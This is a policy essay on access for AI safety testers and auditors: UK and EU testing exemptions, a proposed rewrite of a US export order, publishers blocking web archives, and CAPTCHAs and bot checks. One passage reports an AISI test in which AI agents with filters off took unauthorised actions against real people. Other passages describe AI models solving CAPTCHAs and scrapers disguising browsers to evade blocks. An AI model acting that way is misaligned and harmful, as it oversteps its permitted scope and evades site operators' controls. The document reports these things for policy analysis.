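Laws against child sexual abuse material create a different problem, because the evidence of a fault is itself illegal. British law bans making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones. A tester who asks an image model for one and gets it may have committed a crime, so the tests that find a fault carry the greatest legal risk. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (November 2025) reported that, as a result, developers could not carry out this kind of safety testing.

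That month, the British government proposed a "technology testing defence". The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that it would also cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The authorised testers would include technology companies and child protection charities. According to PublicTechnology (2025), the government planned to bring in experts to make sure testers protected sensitive data, prevented leaks and supported staff whom the work might distress.

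The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the defence as a power that lets a minister permit organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. On that description, the defence protects nobody until a minister uses the power.

Testers will need advance permission more once the rest of the Act applies. A new offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program adapted to create these images. A laboratory that studies how offenders modify models might have to possess one. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) provides defences for the intelligence agencies, for the regulator Ofcom, and for anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime. An outside tester might qualify under crime prevention, but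 would have to prove it in court after being charged. Advance permission is much more useful than that defence to a charity deciding whether to run the tests.

Britain had not put the whole scheme into effect by the summer of 2026. SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published in July, warned that practitioners could not yet use the Act's tools, and in August the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force. It is unclear whether ministers had authorised any testers by late 2026.

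In the United States, federal law also bans this material and has no obvious counterpart to the British defence. A company's safe harbour would not protect a tester from prosecution.

The British plan leaves out journalists and independent researchers unless a minister approves them. Excluding them would be a serious fault in a law about testing chatbots for bias, but it is easier to justify here because leaked images can harm real children and few people need to run the tests.

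### A law that gives access

An exemption lets a tester work if the developer agrees. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act goes further and gives the European Commission a right to evaluate general-purpose models itself. The Commission can use this right when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks.

The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Each request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. Hurel, in her RUSI commentary, contrasts the EU's published powers with the US executive order of 2 June. Under that order, companies can voluntarily give the government an early look at models that meet a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot see which models qualify or why. Hurel also notes that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it regulates them. The power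 is four months old, so there is little experience yet of how well it overcomes that reluctance.

Article 92 might not have helped in June even if it had already applied. Commission officials are foreign nationals, so Anthropic could have faced an EU fine for refusing them access and American penalties for granting it. The exemption therefore has to be in the law that imposes the restriction. A University of Surrey paper on the June events recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another, because commercial contracts are not enough.

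Lifting the ban did not restore equal access. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5, after months of talks.

### Choices for the next order

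Exempting testers by name is faster than exempting them by description, because officials can check a list of ten organisations in a day, while a phrase such as "qualified safety researchers" invites arguments over who qualifies. But a list leaves out everyone the officials did not think of, and officials may be tempted to leave out critics. A good order would name a few testers immediately and give others a quick way to apply.

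The exemption should apply to the organisation, however it gets access to the model. Otherwise, a tester can lose access when a company closes a partner scheme, as the NSA's red teams reportedly did. The exemption should also cover foreign employees and the developer's own safety staff, as the 26 June letter did for Mythos 5.

An expiry date makes officials decide whether the restriction is still necessary. It would not have shortened the June ban much, since the ban lasted only 18 days. But Lutnick had imposed it "until further notice", so on 13 June a laboratory could not know whether to wait a fortnight or abandon a study. The government needs the power to renew an order, because attackers could otherwise wait for it to expire.

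Officials can give reasons for a restriction even when they cannot publish a working method of getting past a filter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* asked the department to explain publicly what threat it was addressing, what would remove the threat, and whether other models might have the same weakness. Exempt testers could receive the technical report in confidence.

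Anthropic has proposed a scale that could make the public reasons more specific. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a way to score each method of getting past safeguards on four points:

- how much ability the method adds to what an attacker can already get from other tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
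- how easily other people could find it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's method would score very low on the first point. The companies that write this scale are also subject to it, so a government should have its own testers do the scoring.

Someone other than the official who signed the order should review it soon after it is issued. A panel from several agencies could meet within a week, when the first test results are in, without delaying the ban.

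### The June order, rewritten

With these changes, the order might look like this in outline:

1. Anthropic needs a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If it cannot check nationality, it must suspend general access.
2. The ban does not apply to the testers named in an annex, including CAISI, AISI and evaluators that already have testing agreements with Anthropic. It does not apply to their named foreign staff or to Anthropic's safety staff.
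3. Exempt testers may use the models only to test their abilities and safeguards. They must use separate accounts, keep records, cut the test systems off from the open internet, and report serious findings to Anthropic and CAISI within a day.
4. Other evaluators may apply, and the department will answer within five working days, with reasons.
5. The department will publish a summary of the threat within two days and give exempt testers the technical evidence.
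6. A panel from several agencies will review the order within seven days, using the testers' results.
7. The order expires after 14 days unless the Commerce Secretary renews it in writing.
8. The department may suspend a tester immediately if it suspects misuse, but must explain why within two days.

Anthropic could check the nationality of a few dozen named testers over a weekend, especially those whose staff it already knew, even though it could not do this for hundreds of millions of users on a Friday evening.

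The exemption would add some risk. A tester could misuse the model, an attacker could steal a login, or a test could go wrong, as happened at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which counts 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm. But AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world, and Mythos 5 was among the models involved, so a government cannot assume that trusted testers are safe. This is why the third clause includes the internet condition.

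The risk also grows with the number of exempt organisations in the annex. Suppose each has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious leak or accident while the order is in force. With 10 organisations, the chance of at least one such incident is about 5%, and with 100 it is about 39%. The damage would usually be limited, because testers would have logins, not the model's weights, and Anthropic can close a login.

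The government could reduce the risk further by treating the two models differently. Fable 5 has filters, and the public had already used it for three days, so letting 30 vetted evaluators keep using it would add little danger. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity filters, so the government might limit it to three or four institutes with secure test systems. On 26 June, Lutnick did nearly the opposite by releasing Mythos 5 to approved organisations while Fable 5 stayed off. This helped the companies that defend power grids and banks, but independent evaluators still could not test the filter that had caused the dispute.

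## Blocking AI crawlers without closing web archives

Much of the public evidence about AI companies is on ordinary web pages, such as news reports, published policies and users' complaints. Each site's owner decides which programs may copy its pages. By May 2026, hundreds of news sites had told the Internet Archive not to crawl them, mostly because they feared AI companies would collect their articles from the archive.

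A site can use a few lines of text to bar AI crawlers and still admit an archive. But those lines don't stop an AI company from getting the site's pages from the archive, which is what worries the publishers.

### How a site turns crawlers away

A well-behaved crawler starts by fetching the site's robots.txt file and looking for rules under its own name. If it finds some, it follows those and ignores the rest. Otherwise it follows any rules marked with an asterisk, which apply to every crawler the file doesn't name. This file bars the crawlers with which OpenAI and Anthropic gather training data, and admits one that belongs to the Internet Archive:

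```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: archive.org_bot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. The last two lines have no effect yet, because a crawler may visit any page that the file doesn't forbid. If the owner adds a general ban under the asterisk, those lines will exempt the archive from it.

A site that blocks crawlers by name can refuse one use and allow another only if the company gives the crawler for each use a different name. According to a Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot to run ChatGPT's search, so a site can block one and allow the other. The site's owner still has to know every company's crawler names and keep the list up to date.

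People also get crawler names wrong. Wired's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported that 23 major news sites were blocking a crawler called ia_archiverbot. But Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, says it doesn't use that name, according to *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) in Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. A site that blocks only ia_archiverbot may therefore not be keeping the archive out.

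More fundamentally, robots.txt covers crawling, not what anyone does with the content afterwards, as Google explained in a video in October (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). If an AI crawler obeys the New York Times's file and stays off the newspaper's site, but then visits the Wayback Machine, it finds the archive's robots.txt file there, not the newspaper's. The developer Nick Heer, quoted in Nieman Lab's newsletter, pointed out that neither AI scrapers nor the archive applies the original site's rules to the archived copy.

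The site's server enforces a hard block, so it doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation. The server checks each request, usually by the crawler's stated name and network address, and sends blocked crawlers an error message instead of the page. A crawler can still get in by giving a false name (which signed crawler identities are meant to prevent) or by using other people's network addresses. One site operator, commenting anonymously under Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, described AI crawlers that switched to cloud services or home internet connections after each block. The comment is weak evidence, but it fits how hard blocks work. They are most reliable against crawlers that give their real names, as the Internet Archive's do.

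### What Nieman Lab counted

In January 2026, Deck and Tameez searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites in a database kept by the journalist Ben Welsh. They found 241 sites that barred at least one of four crawler names associated with the Internet Archive. By May they had found 382 such sites in 10 countries, 93% of them in the United States. Local news outlets made up 342 of the 382. Nobody seems to have published a newer count by early December.

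The January figure mostly reflects a decision by one company, USA Today Co., formerly Gannett. It owned 18% of the sites in the database, or about 210, and all of them barred the same two crawlers, according to the January report as quoted by Techdirt. That leaves about 31 blocking sites among the other 957, or 3%. By May the practice had spread. Many of the blocking sites then belonged to McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing, which are among the country's seven largest local news publishers.

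It is harder to say how fast the blocking spread, because Deck and Tameez found some of the extra sites by checking files outside the database, and in May they searched for a crawler name, Heritrix, that they had not included in January. Some of the 141 extra sites may already have been blocking the archive in January. For the same reason, dividing 382 by 1,167 does not give a reliable figure for the share of news sites that block the archive.

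The count also includes sites that block only a crawler name the Wayback Machine doesn't use, and it omits restrictions that don't appear in robots.txt. It covers some European media, but none from Germany as of May, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*.

### What the large publishers chose

The New York Times hard-blocks the Internet Archive's crawlers, and at the end of 2025 it also added archive.org_bot to its robots.txt file. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content — including by AI companies — without authorization".

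USA Today Co. added its robots.txt rules in 2025, and some of its newspapers went further. Looking up the Des Moines Register in the Wayback Machine brings up a message that the archive has excluded the address. The exclusion also hides older copies, so readers can no longer check what the newspaper published years before the dispute over AI began.

The Guardian still does not block the archive's crawler, according to Wired. It arranged for the archive to exclude its articles from the archive's data interface and from the Wayback Machine's public pages, though its home pages and topic pages remain visible. If the archive still stores the articles, it could show them again one day, which it can't do with New York Times pages it never copied.

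Reddit announced in 2025 that it would block the Internet Archive from its forums. Techdirt attributes this to money, since Reddit sells its users' posts to AI companies and free copies in the archive compete with the paid ones. The Financial Times blocks every bot from its paywalled articles, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Internet Archive, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

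Some of the outlets that block the archive still use it for their own reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether AI companies really use the back door

The publishers' worry has some basis. In 2023, the Washington Post found pages from the Wayback Machine in C4, a collection of web text from 2019 that Google and Meta had used to train models. This shows that AI developers have trained on material from the archive at least once, but not that they took these newspapers' articles from it or still use it.

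Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, was most concerned about the archive's data interface. AI companies look for large, orderly collections of text, and he said the interface "would have been an obvious place to plug their own machines into". He thought the Wayback Machine's ordinary pages were "less risky" because their data is less well structured.

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. The Guardian said it had no documented case of this and was acting as a precaution. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, called publishers' blocks "an overreaction to a problem that probably isn't really a problem", according to *Wayback Machine Director* (2026).

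The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because we would expect publishers to have no proof even if the copying were happening. A publisher's logs record visits to its own site, but only the archive's logs record copying from the Wayback Machine. The archive could help settle the question by publishing how many bulk copying attempts it detects, how many it stops and which publishers' pages they target.

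Publishers also block archives for reasons other than AI. The New York Times barred one archive crawler in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that publishers have had the same fight with the Internet Archive since it began, and that AI companies set off the latest round. As profits from news shrink, publishers guard their articles more closely.

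### What people checking AI companies lose

In January 2024, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. Verifying that report today requires a dated copy of the old page. Anthropic also changed the Claude Fable 5 system card, and Willison's blog preserves the original passage on hidden limits.

These cases support keeping archives open, but the newspaper blocks caused no harm in them. OpenAI's policies and Anthropic's system cards are on the companies' own sites, where a newspaper's robots.txt file has no effect. OpenAI also explained its change when reporters asked, and Anthropic announced its own, so neither company was caught denying what it had once written.

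When newspapers block web archives, they remove a different kind of evidence. Executives often make promises in interviews, and local papers are often the first to report that a police force has bought facial recognition or that a council has approved a data centre. Without an archive, those reports can disappear when a newspaper edits them or closes. The examples that Deck and Tameez collected come from local reporting and history, not from investigations of AI companies. B.J. Mendelson, for example, edits a newsletter in New York State and relies on archived stories from local outlets that have since closed. The loss to AI oversight is mostly a risk so far, but it is plausible and will probably grow as more pages change.

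How often the archive visits also matters. If a crawler copies a page every *T* hours and the original wording stays up for *d* hours, where *d* is shorter than *T*, then

chance of saving the original = *d* ÷ *T*

If a newspaper changes a quotation six hours after publishing it, an archive that visits daily has a 25% chance of having saved the original, an archive that visits weekly has less than a 4% chance, and an archive that is blocked entirely has none. A site worried about server load could reasonably ask the archive to visit old articles less often, but it should let the crawler return to new ones several times on the first day, when editors make many of their changes.

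The publishers also lose a backup of their own material. Graham says a senior researcher thanked him for material in the Wayback Machine that the researcher's organisation could no longer find in its own archives.

### Refusing a use instead of a visitor

Publishers have several ways to protect their articles without stopping the archive from making copies.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs or misses |
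|---|---|---|
| Refusing AI training by purpose | The archive's access to every page | Only companies that choose to comply are affected |
| Limits on bulk copying from the archive | Checks of individual pages | Large research projects slow down, and scrapers with many addresses get through |
| Delayed public display | A complete record, and sales of recent news | Reporters have to wait, and old articles still become available |
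| Deposit with a library | A complete record, even if the publisher closes | Readers may have to visit the building |
| Lawsuits and licences | The publisher's income, with no effect on archives | They are slow, expensive and hard for a small newspaper to use |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has been working on the first of these since early 2025. Its AI Preferences group wants to let sites specify how others may use a page, as well as who may fetch it. An attempt to reach final agreement failed, and by November 2025 the group was "back to square one", according to a summary of its meeting published by the IETF (2025).

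The August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defines two uses. AI training means using a page to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Search means selecting pages and directing people to them, with a link to the original. A site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data would write:

```
search=y, train-ai=n
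```

*「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026) describes a September version with three categories. The group is still arguing about answers that an AI system writes after looking up live pages.

Neither category in the August draft covers archiving. An archive that stores dated copies isn't training a model, and it isn't a search engine under the draft's definition because it shows readers the copy instead of sending them to the original. A site that refuses training therefore expresses no preference about archives. This helps archives because publishers can refuse AI training without also refusing preservation.

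The August 2025 text, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025), supported archives more explicitly. It gave the example of a heritage organisation that disregards a site's refusal of automated processing so that it can give people access to its web collections. The 2026 draft has no such example and does not specify when someone may disregard a preference. In a June article on Techdirt, Tori Noble of the EFF warned that some companies were trying to build their business models into IETF standards, at the expense of archives, journalists and researchers who rely on automated access. The two narrow categories seem fairly safe for archives. A broad refusal of all automated processing would be much more dangerous, because a publisher could use it to stop AI training and refuse archiving without meaning to.

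On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler method, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had written up as a proposal. A site adds two lines to its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line names a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. All four companies will read it as a refusal of AI training, so the owner no longer needs a separate rule for each. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have not given a date. The IETF has not endorsed the proposal. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway because the companies behind it are so large. She regrets that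 it has no matching line for search.

The change also ends a confusing double use of the NoArchive tag at Microsoft. The tag originally told search engines not to show stored copies of a page, but sites have also been able to use it to keep their pages out of Microsoft's AI training. According to Rijo, it will stop working as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, and site owners will have to refuse AI use explicitly.

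None of this yet covers the copies in the Wayback Machine, because the refusal stays in the publisher's robots.txt file. A companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), describes how a server can attach a preference to a page when sending it. An archive could save the publisher's refusal with each copy and send the two out together. The refusal would still apply if the archive's own settings were more permissive, because Keller and Thomson's rule is that the most restrictive of any conflicting preferences applies.

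That would close the gap Heer described, at least for companies that honour the signal. Keller and Thomson write that "preferences are not a security mechanism". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some outside pressure to comply, because companies that sign it commit to following machine-readable preferences, as Cooper notes. But the operators of scrapers that hide behind home internet connections have not signed the code.

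### Limits inside the archive

The archive can make bulk copying harder for scrapers that ignore such requests. It already limits bulk downloads, works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor bots, and allows people to use its collections only for scholarship or research.

Suppose an archive lets each visitor open 200 pages a day. A reporter comparing 12 versions of each of 10 policy pages needs 120 pages and can finish that afternoon. Downloading a million news articles from one internet address would take 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, but a scraper with 5,000 addresses could finish in a day. The limit would stop small or careless companies and make scraping more expensive for the rest.

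Limits can also keep out the people the archive is for. A commenter on Techdirt reported that the archive blocked them for 15 minutes after two articles, then indefinitely after one more. Nobody has verified the complaint, and the archive may have adjusted the limit since. As with model testers, the archive could set a much higher limit for researchers who register and describe their project.

Hahn's view of the risks supports a narrower restriction than the one the Guardian chose. If the data interface is the main danger, a publisher can ask the archive to exclude its articles from that interface but still let people open them one at a time. A reporter could check a single quotation as before, but a researcher studying 50,000 articles would need a separate arrangement.

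### Copying now and showing later

The site operator who described the evasive AI crawlers suggested that publishers give the archive a private feed under embargo. The archive would copy everything immediately and show it to the public later. The operator had made similar arrangements with a few academics.

A delay protects a publisher's sales of recent news, including to AI companies that want current articles for their chatbots' answers. It does less to protect the text as training material, because a model can learn from a two-year-old article almost as well as from a new one.

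The wait would be a serious problem for people who check AI companies. With a six-month delay, archived articles about the June order against Claude Fable 5 would have stayed hidden until December, after Anthropic had released two newer versions of the model. The archive could end the delay early for any page that the publisher changes or takes down, releasing the old version when it detects the change on its next visit. Publishers would have to accept that this would also expose corrections they would rather not draw attention to.

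Depositing copies with a national library would protect the record even if both the publisher and the Internet Archive disappeared. Britain's legal deposit libraries are already allowed to copy British websites, but readers can see many of the copies only on the libraries' premises. This restriction stops almost all bulk scraping, though a reporter in Nairobi who wants to check a British newspaper's story about an AI company may have to find someone in London to look it up.

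Graham said in May that the archive was talking with many publishers. By early December, neither side seems to have announced an agreement on delays, deposits or anything else. Fines Schlumberger (2026) wrote in late November, in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA*, that demand for AI training data was also straining free encyclopedias, software collections and open scientific repositories, so other public collections need such terms too.

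### Making AI companies pay instead

Publishers' main complaint is against the companies that train AI on their work. The New York Times and newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing two of them, OpenAI and Microsoft, over copyright. In July 2025, Alden ran an editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers demanding that AI companies get permission and pay fairly. Both publishers also restrict the archive, so they evidently don't consider a lawsuit enough protection while it is pending.

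A licence can target AI companies' use of archived articles more precisely than a crawler block can. The AI company could promise not to collect the publisher's articles from anyone else's copies, and let an auditor check its training data for pages from the Wayback Machine. The publisher would then have much less to fear from the archive and could readmit the archive's crawler. This works only with companies that buy licences, and a small local newspaper has little power to demand an audit. Publishers could bargain as a group, as several large chains are already doing in court, and include local papers in the deal.

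## Using CAPTCHAs and closing data interfaces without shutting out auditors

A robots.txt file stops only the crawlers that obey it, so many websites also test every visitor for signs of automation. Some platforms have closed the data interfaces that researchers used to collect posts in bulk, or begun charging high prices for them. Both measures can also keep out people who use automated tools to check AI systems.

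### How websites tell people from programs

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to keep programs out. Early ones showed distorted text. Newer ones ask visitors to click on pictures in order or drag a puzzle piece into place, and some also check whether the mouse moves the way a person would move it.

Browser checks usually run without the visitor noticing. Every browser sends a short description of itself with each request, and the site can also run a script that inspects the browser. Researchers often use tools such as Playwright, which operates a real browser automatically. When Playwright controls a browser, the setting `navigator.webdriver` is "true", and the site's script can read it. Scripts also look for traces of other automation tools and for fonts or graphics that don't match the browser's description.

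A proof-of-work check makes the browser do a small calculation before it can open the page. Typically, it must find a number that a hash function scrambles into a result starting with *k* zero bits. The browser can only guess, so it needs about 2ᵏ attempts on average, and each extra zero bit doubles the work.

Requiring a calculation before each page loads slows down anyone opening many pages, though it doesn't identify programs. If each page takes one second of computing, someone who reads 20 pages spends 20 seconds, while a scraper collecting a million pages needs about 278 hours. Renting a processor for that long costs only about $10, at a few cents an hour, so the check mainly stops crawlers too crude to do the calculation. Many crawlers seem to be that crude. When the free software project GNOME tried such a check in 2025, 2,690 of 84,056 requests (3.2%) passed, according to Slashdot.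 Some people on phones waited up to two minutes for a page.

AI models have become much better at CAPTCHAs. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reported that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every model did far worse. A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%, while the weakest model solved 9%. Success fell when the page was cluttered or when the clicks and drags also had to look right. Developers have released stronger models since then, and in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), special training raised one model's success rate from 39% to 84%.

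A scraper can also try again. If it solves 70% of puzzles and the site allows three independent attempts, it gets in about 97% of the time.

### Why honest tools get blocked

Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, measured how much less often websites block a program that hides what it is. They visited 10,000 popular sites with automated Firefox and Chromium browsers, each run with and without a visible window. Researchers often run browsers without a window, known as headless mode, because it needs less computing power. About 15% of the sites blocked headless Chromium, which identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome", compared with about 7% for each of the other three set-ups.

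The researchers then returned to 798 sites that had refused only headless Chromium, this time changing the browser's description to match that of the ordinary version. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) let it in.

A scraper can therefore get past most of these blocks by changing a few words in its description of itself, while an auditor who keeps the description honest stays blocked. Getting into the remaining quarter of the sites took a better disguise, which a company that sells data can afford to develop. For Tech Policy Press' *Why commercial tools can scrape social media but researchers can't*, investigators posed as customers and interviewed 21 companies that monitor social media. Many relied on scraping or bought scraped data. One representative said that after Facebook added restrictions, "we found a way to get more data".

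An auditor could use the same tricks, but a university ethics board may object to disguising a crawler. A site that discovers the disguise also has a stronger case for banning or suing the auditor.

### What the checks protect

Websites have good reasons to control automated visits. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, found that bots made about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near its readers and serves less popular ones from a central data centre, which costs more. Crawlers use the central data centre more because they copy everything, while people tend to read the same articles. If both percentages cover the same pages, a bot's page view caused about three and a half times as much expensive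 traffic as a person's.

On one day in December 2024, the University of North Carolina library's catalogue received 648,861 requests from 22,861 internet addresses. These included 11,329 searches that combined "Finnish" and "Music", compared with 15 such searches in all of November. *Mitigating Aggressive Crawler Traffic in the Age of Generative AI* (Casden, Romani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scrapers came through home internet connections and adapted to each new block. The average address made only about 28 requests that day, so a limit per address that was low enough to stop the scrapers would also have stopped ordinary readers. Casden and colleagues suspect the scrapers were collecting data for AI training but could not prove who sent the traffic.

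Other libraries and archives report similar trouble. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) surveyed 43 cultural institutions. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 blamed bots collecting AI training data, though Weinberg acknowledges that institutions with problems were more likely to respond. Casden and colleagues report that about three-quarters of the institutions in that survey were taking action against bots. They report about the same share for a survey by COAR, an association of research repositories, which Shearer and Walk (2025) describe in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*.

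These defences also stop welcome visitors. COAR (2025) warned that some repositories had blocked all machine access and accidentally cut off scholarly search services and directories. It did not report how many services were affected. The North Carolina library had only two reported problems in the four months after it installed Turnstile, a mostly invisible check from Cloudflare. But it had exempted people on campus, and an outside researcher whose program failed might have given up without complaining.

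### How auditors use test accounts

Checking a recommendation system is harder than copying public pages, because each user sees something different. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video app recommends more AI-generated political videos to young people. The researcher creates 100 accounts with a stated age of 18 and 100 with a stated age of 50. A program plays the same ten videos on each account and records the next 100 recommendations. The accounts differ only in stated age, so a clear difference between the groups' recommendations probably comes from how the app treats age.

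The platform's bot checks can stop this comparison when the researcher opens the accounts or at any point afterwards. They can also invalidate it without stopping it. If the platform closes 40 of the younger accounts and 10 of the older ones, the remaining accounts may differ in ways other than age, such as how quickly they scrolled. Platforms' terms commonly forbid false accounts and automated collection, so the researcher also risks losing real accounts.

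Researchers can ask volunteers to install software that records what they see. This lets researchers avoid using fake accounts, but it takes longer, and people who volunteer may not be typical users.

An official data interface cannot fully replace either method. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), earlier studies found that platforms give researchers different data from what ordinary users see, and platforms largely decide which formats, accounts and older records to include. An auditor who relies only on the interface therefore trusts the company being audited to choose the evidence.

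### What goes missing from the results

Blocked sites bias a study if they differ from the rest. Gundelach and colleagues found that blocking depended mainly on which company delivered a site's pages. Of the sites on Cloudflare, 37% blocked at least one of their four browsers, compared with 26% on Akamai and 5% on Google. Researchers cannot correct for this by choosing a better random sample, because they don't know beforehand which sites will block them.

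The possible error is easy to calculate. If a fraction *b* of sites block the crawler, and a share *s* of the remaining sites have some feature, the true share lies between

(1 − *b*) × *s* and (1 − *b*) × *s* + *b*

Suppose an auditor finds an AI chatbot on 30% of the sites its crawler can access. If 15% of sites block the crawler, the true share of all sites with a chatbot could be from 25.5% to 40.5%. If only 7% block it, the range narrows to 27.9% to 34.9%.

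Readers need to know how many sites blocked a study's automated browser to judge what the study missed. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers from leading conferences that had used automated browsers. Only 5% gave this number, and 83% did not discuss blocking at all. Gundelach and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which automated visits missed up to 45% of the sites that tracked real users by their browsers' features, largely because of bot checks and cookie banners.

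Their own study didn't measure how blocking changes a finding. It also visited only home pages, and did so from one German data centre. Many site operators distrust data-centre addresses, so a researcher on a home connection might see fewer blocks. But they counted only open refusals, so a site that showed the crawler a different page without an error message would have counted as a success.

### How X and Reddit closed their interfaces

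*Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) describes how Twitter used to be unusually open to academics, with several interfaces for searching and collecting posts. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, the company announced that it would end free access. That summer, Musk complained that AI companies were scraping vast amounts of data, and he temporarily limited how many posts each person could read. Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge heavy users of its interface. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, did not want to give valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free.

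X and Reddit had a reasonable complaint about AI developers, but their prices and rules also applied to researchers. According to the University of Bath's *Study warns API restrictions by social media platforms threaten research*, academics can no longer use X data to study individuals' health or political views, and Reddit prohibits machine learning on its users' posts. The ban on studying individuals' health protects privacy, so more access is not always better. Reddit's ban is harder to defend when it stops a researcher from training a program to recognise AI-generated posts.

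In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters. The researchers said they had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of X, 30 of which were cancelled. The coalition campaigns for data access and its respondents were not a random sample, so the survey cannot show what share of all research stopped. No newer count seems to exist.

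*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that, among other platforms, Bluesky has an open interface, TikTok makes researchers apply, and X gives free access only where EU law specifies it. Even approved researchers may not get enough data. TikTok limits how many posts an account can collect each day, and a researcher at Democracy Reporting International said this can make it "impossible to study anything at scale", in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*.

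### What Article 40 gives researchers

The law is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), and it covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes the two ways to get data under the article.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and comments that anyone can see | Records of what users were shown and of moderation decisions |
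| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who handles the request | The platform | A national regulator |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

On both routes, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children. Applicants don't have to be European, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. A freelance journalist may struggle to qualify even for public data, and a for-profit newspaper probably wouldn't qualify.

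The route to non-public data has five steps:

1. The researchers apply through an EU portal. They specify the data they need, why they need it and how they will protect it.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base checks the researchers and the project.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.
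5. The researchers get access under the agreed conditions and must publish their results free of charge.

Researchers have difficulty asking for specific data when only the platform knows what it records. *Seeing in the dark* (2026) argues that they therefore need broad access to data about how a whole platform operates. The platforms' best reply is that broad access exposes more of their users' private lives. A public list of the kinds of data each platform holds would help researchers make specific requests without exposing more about users.

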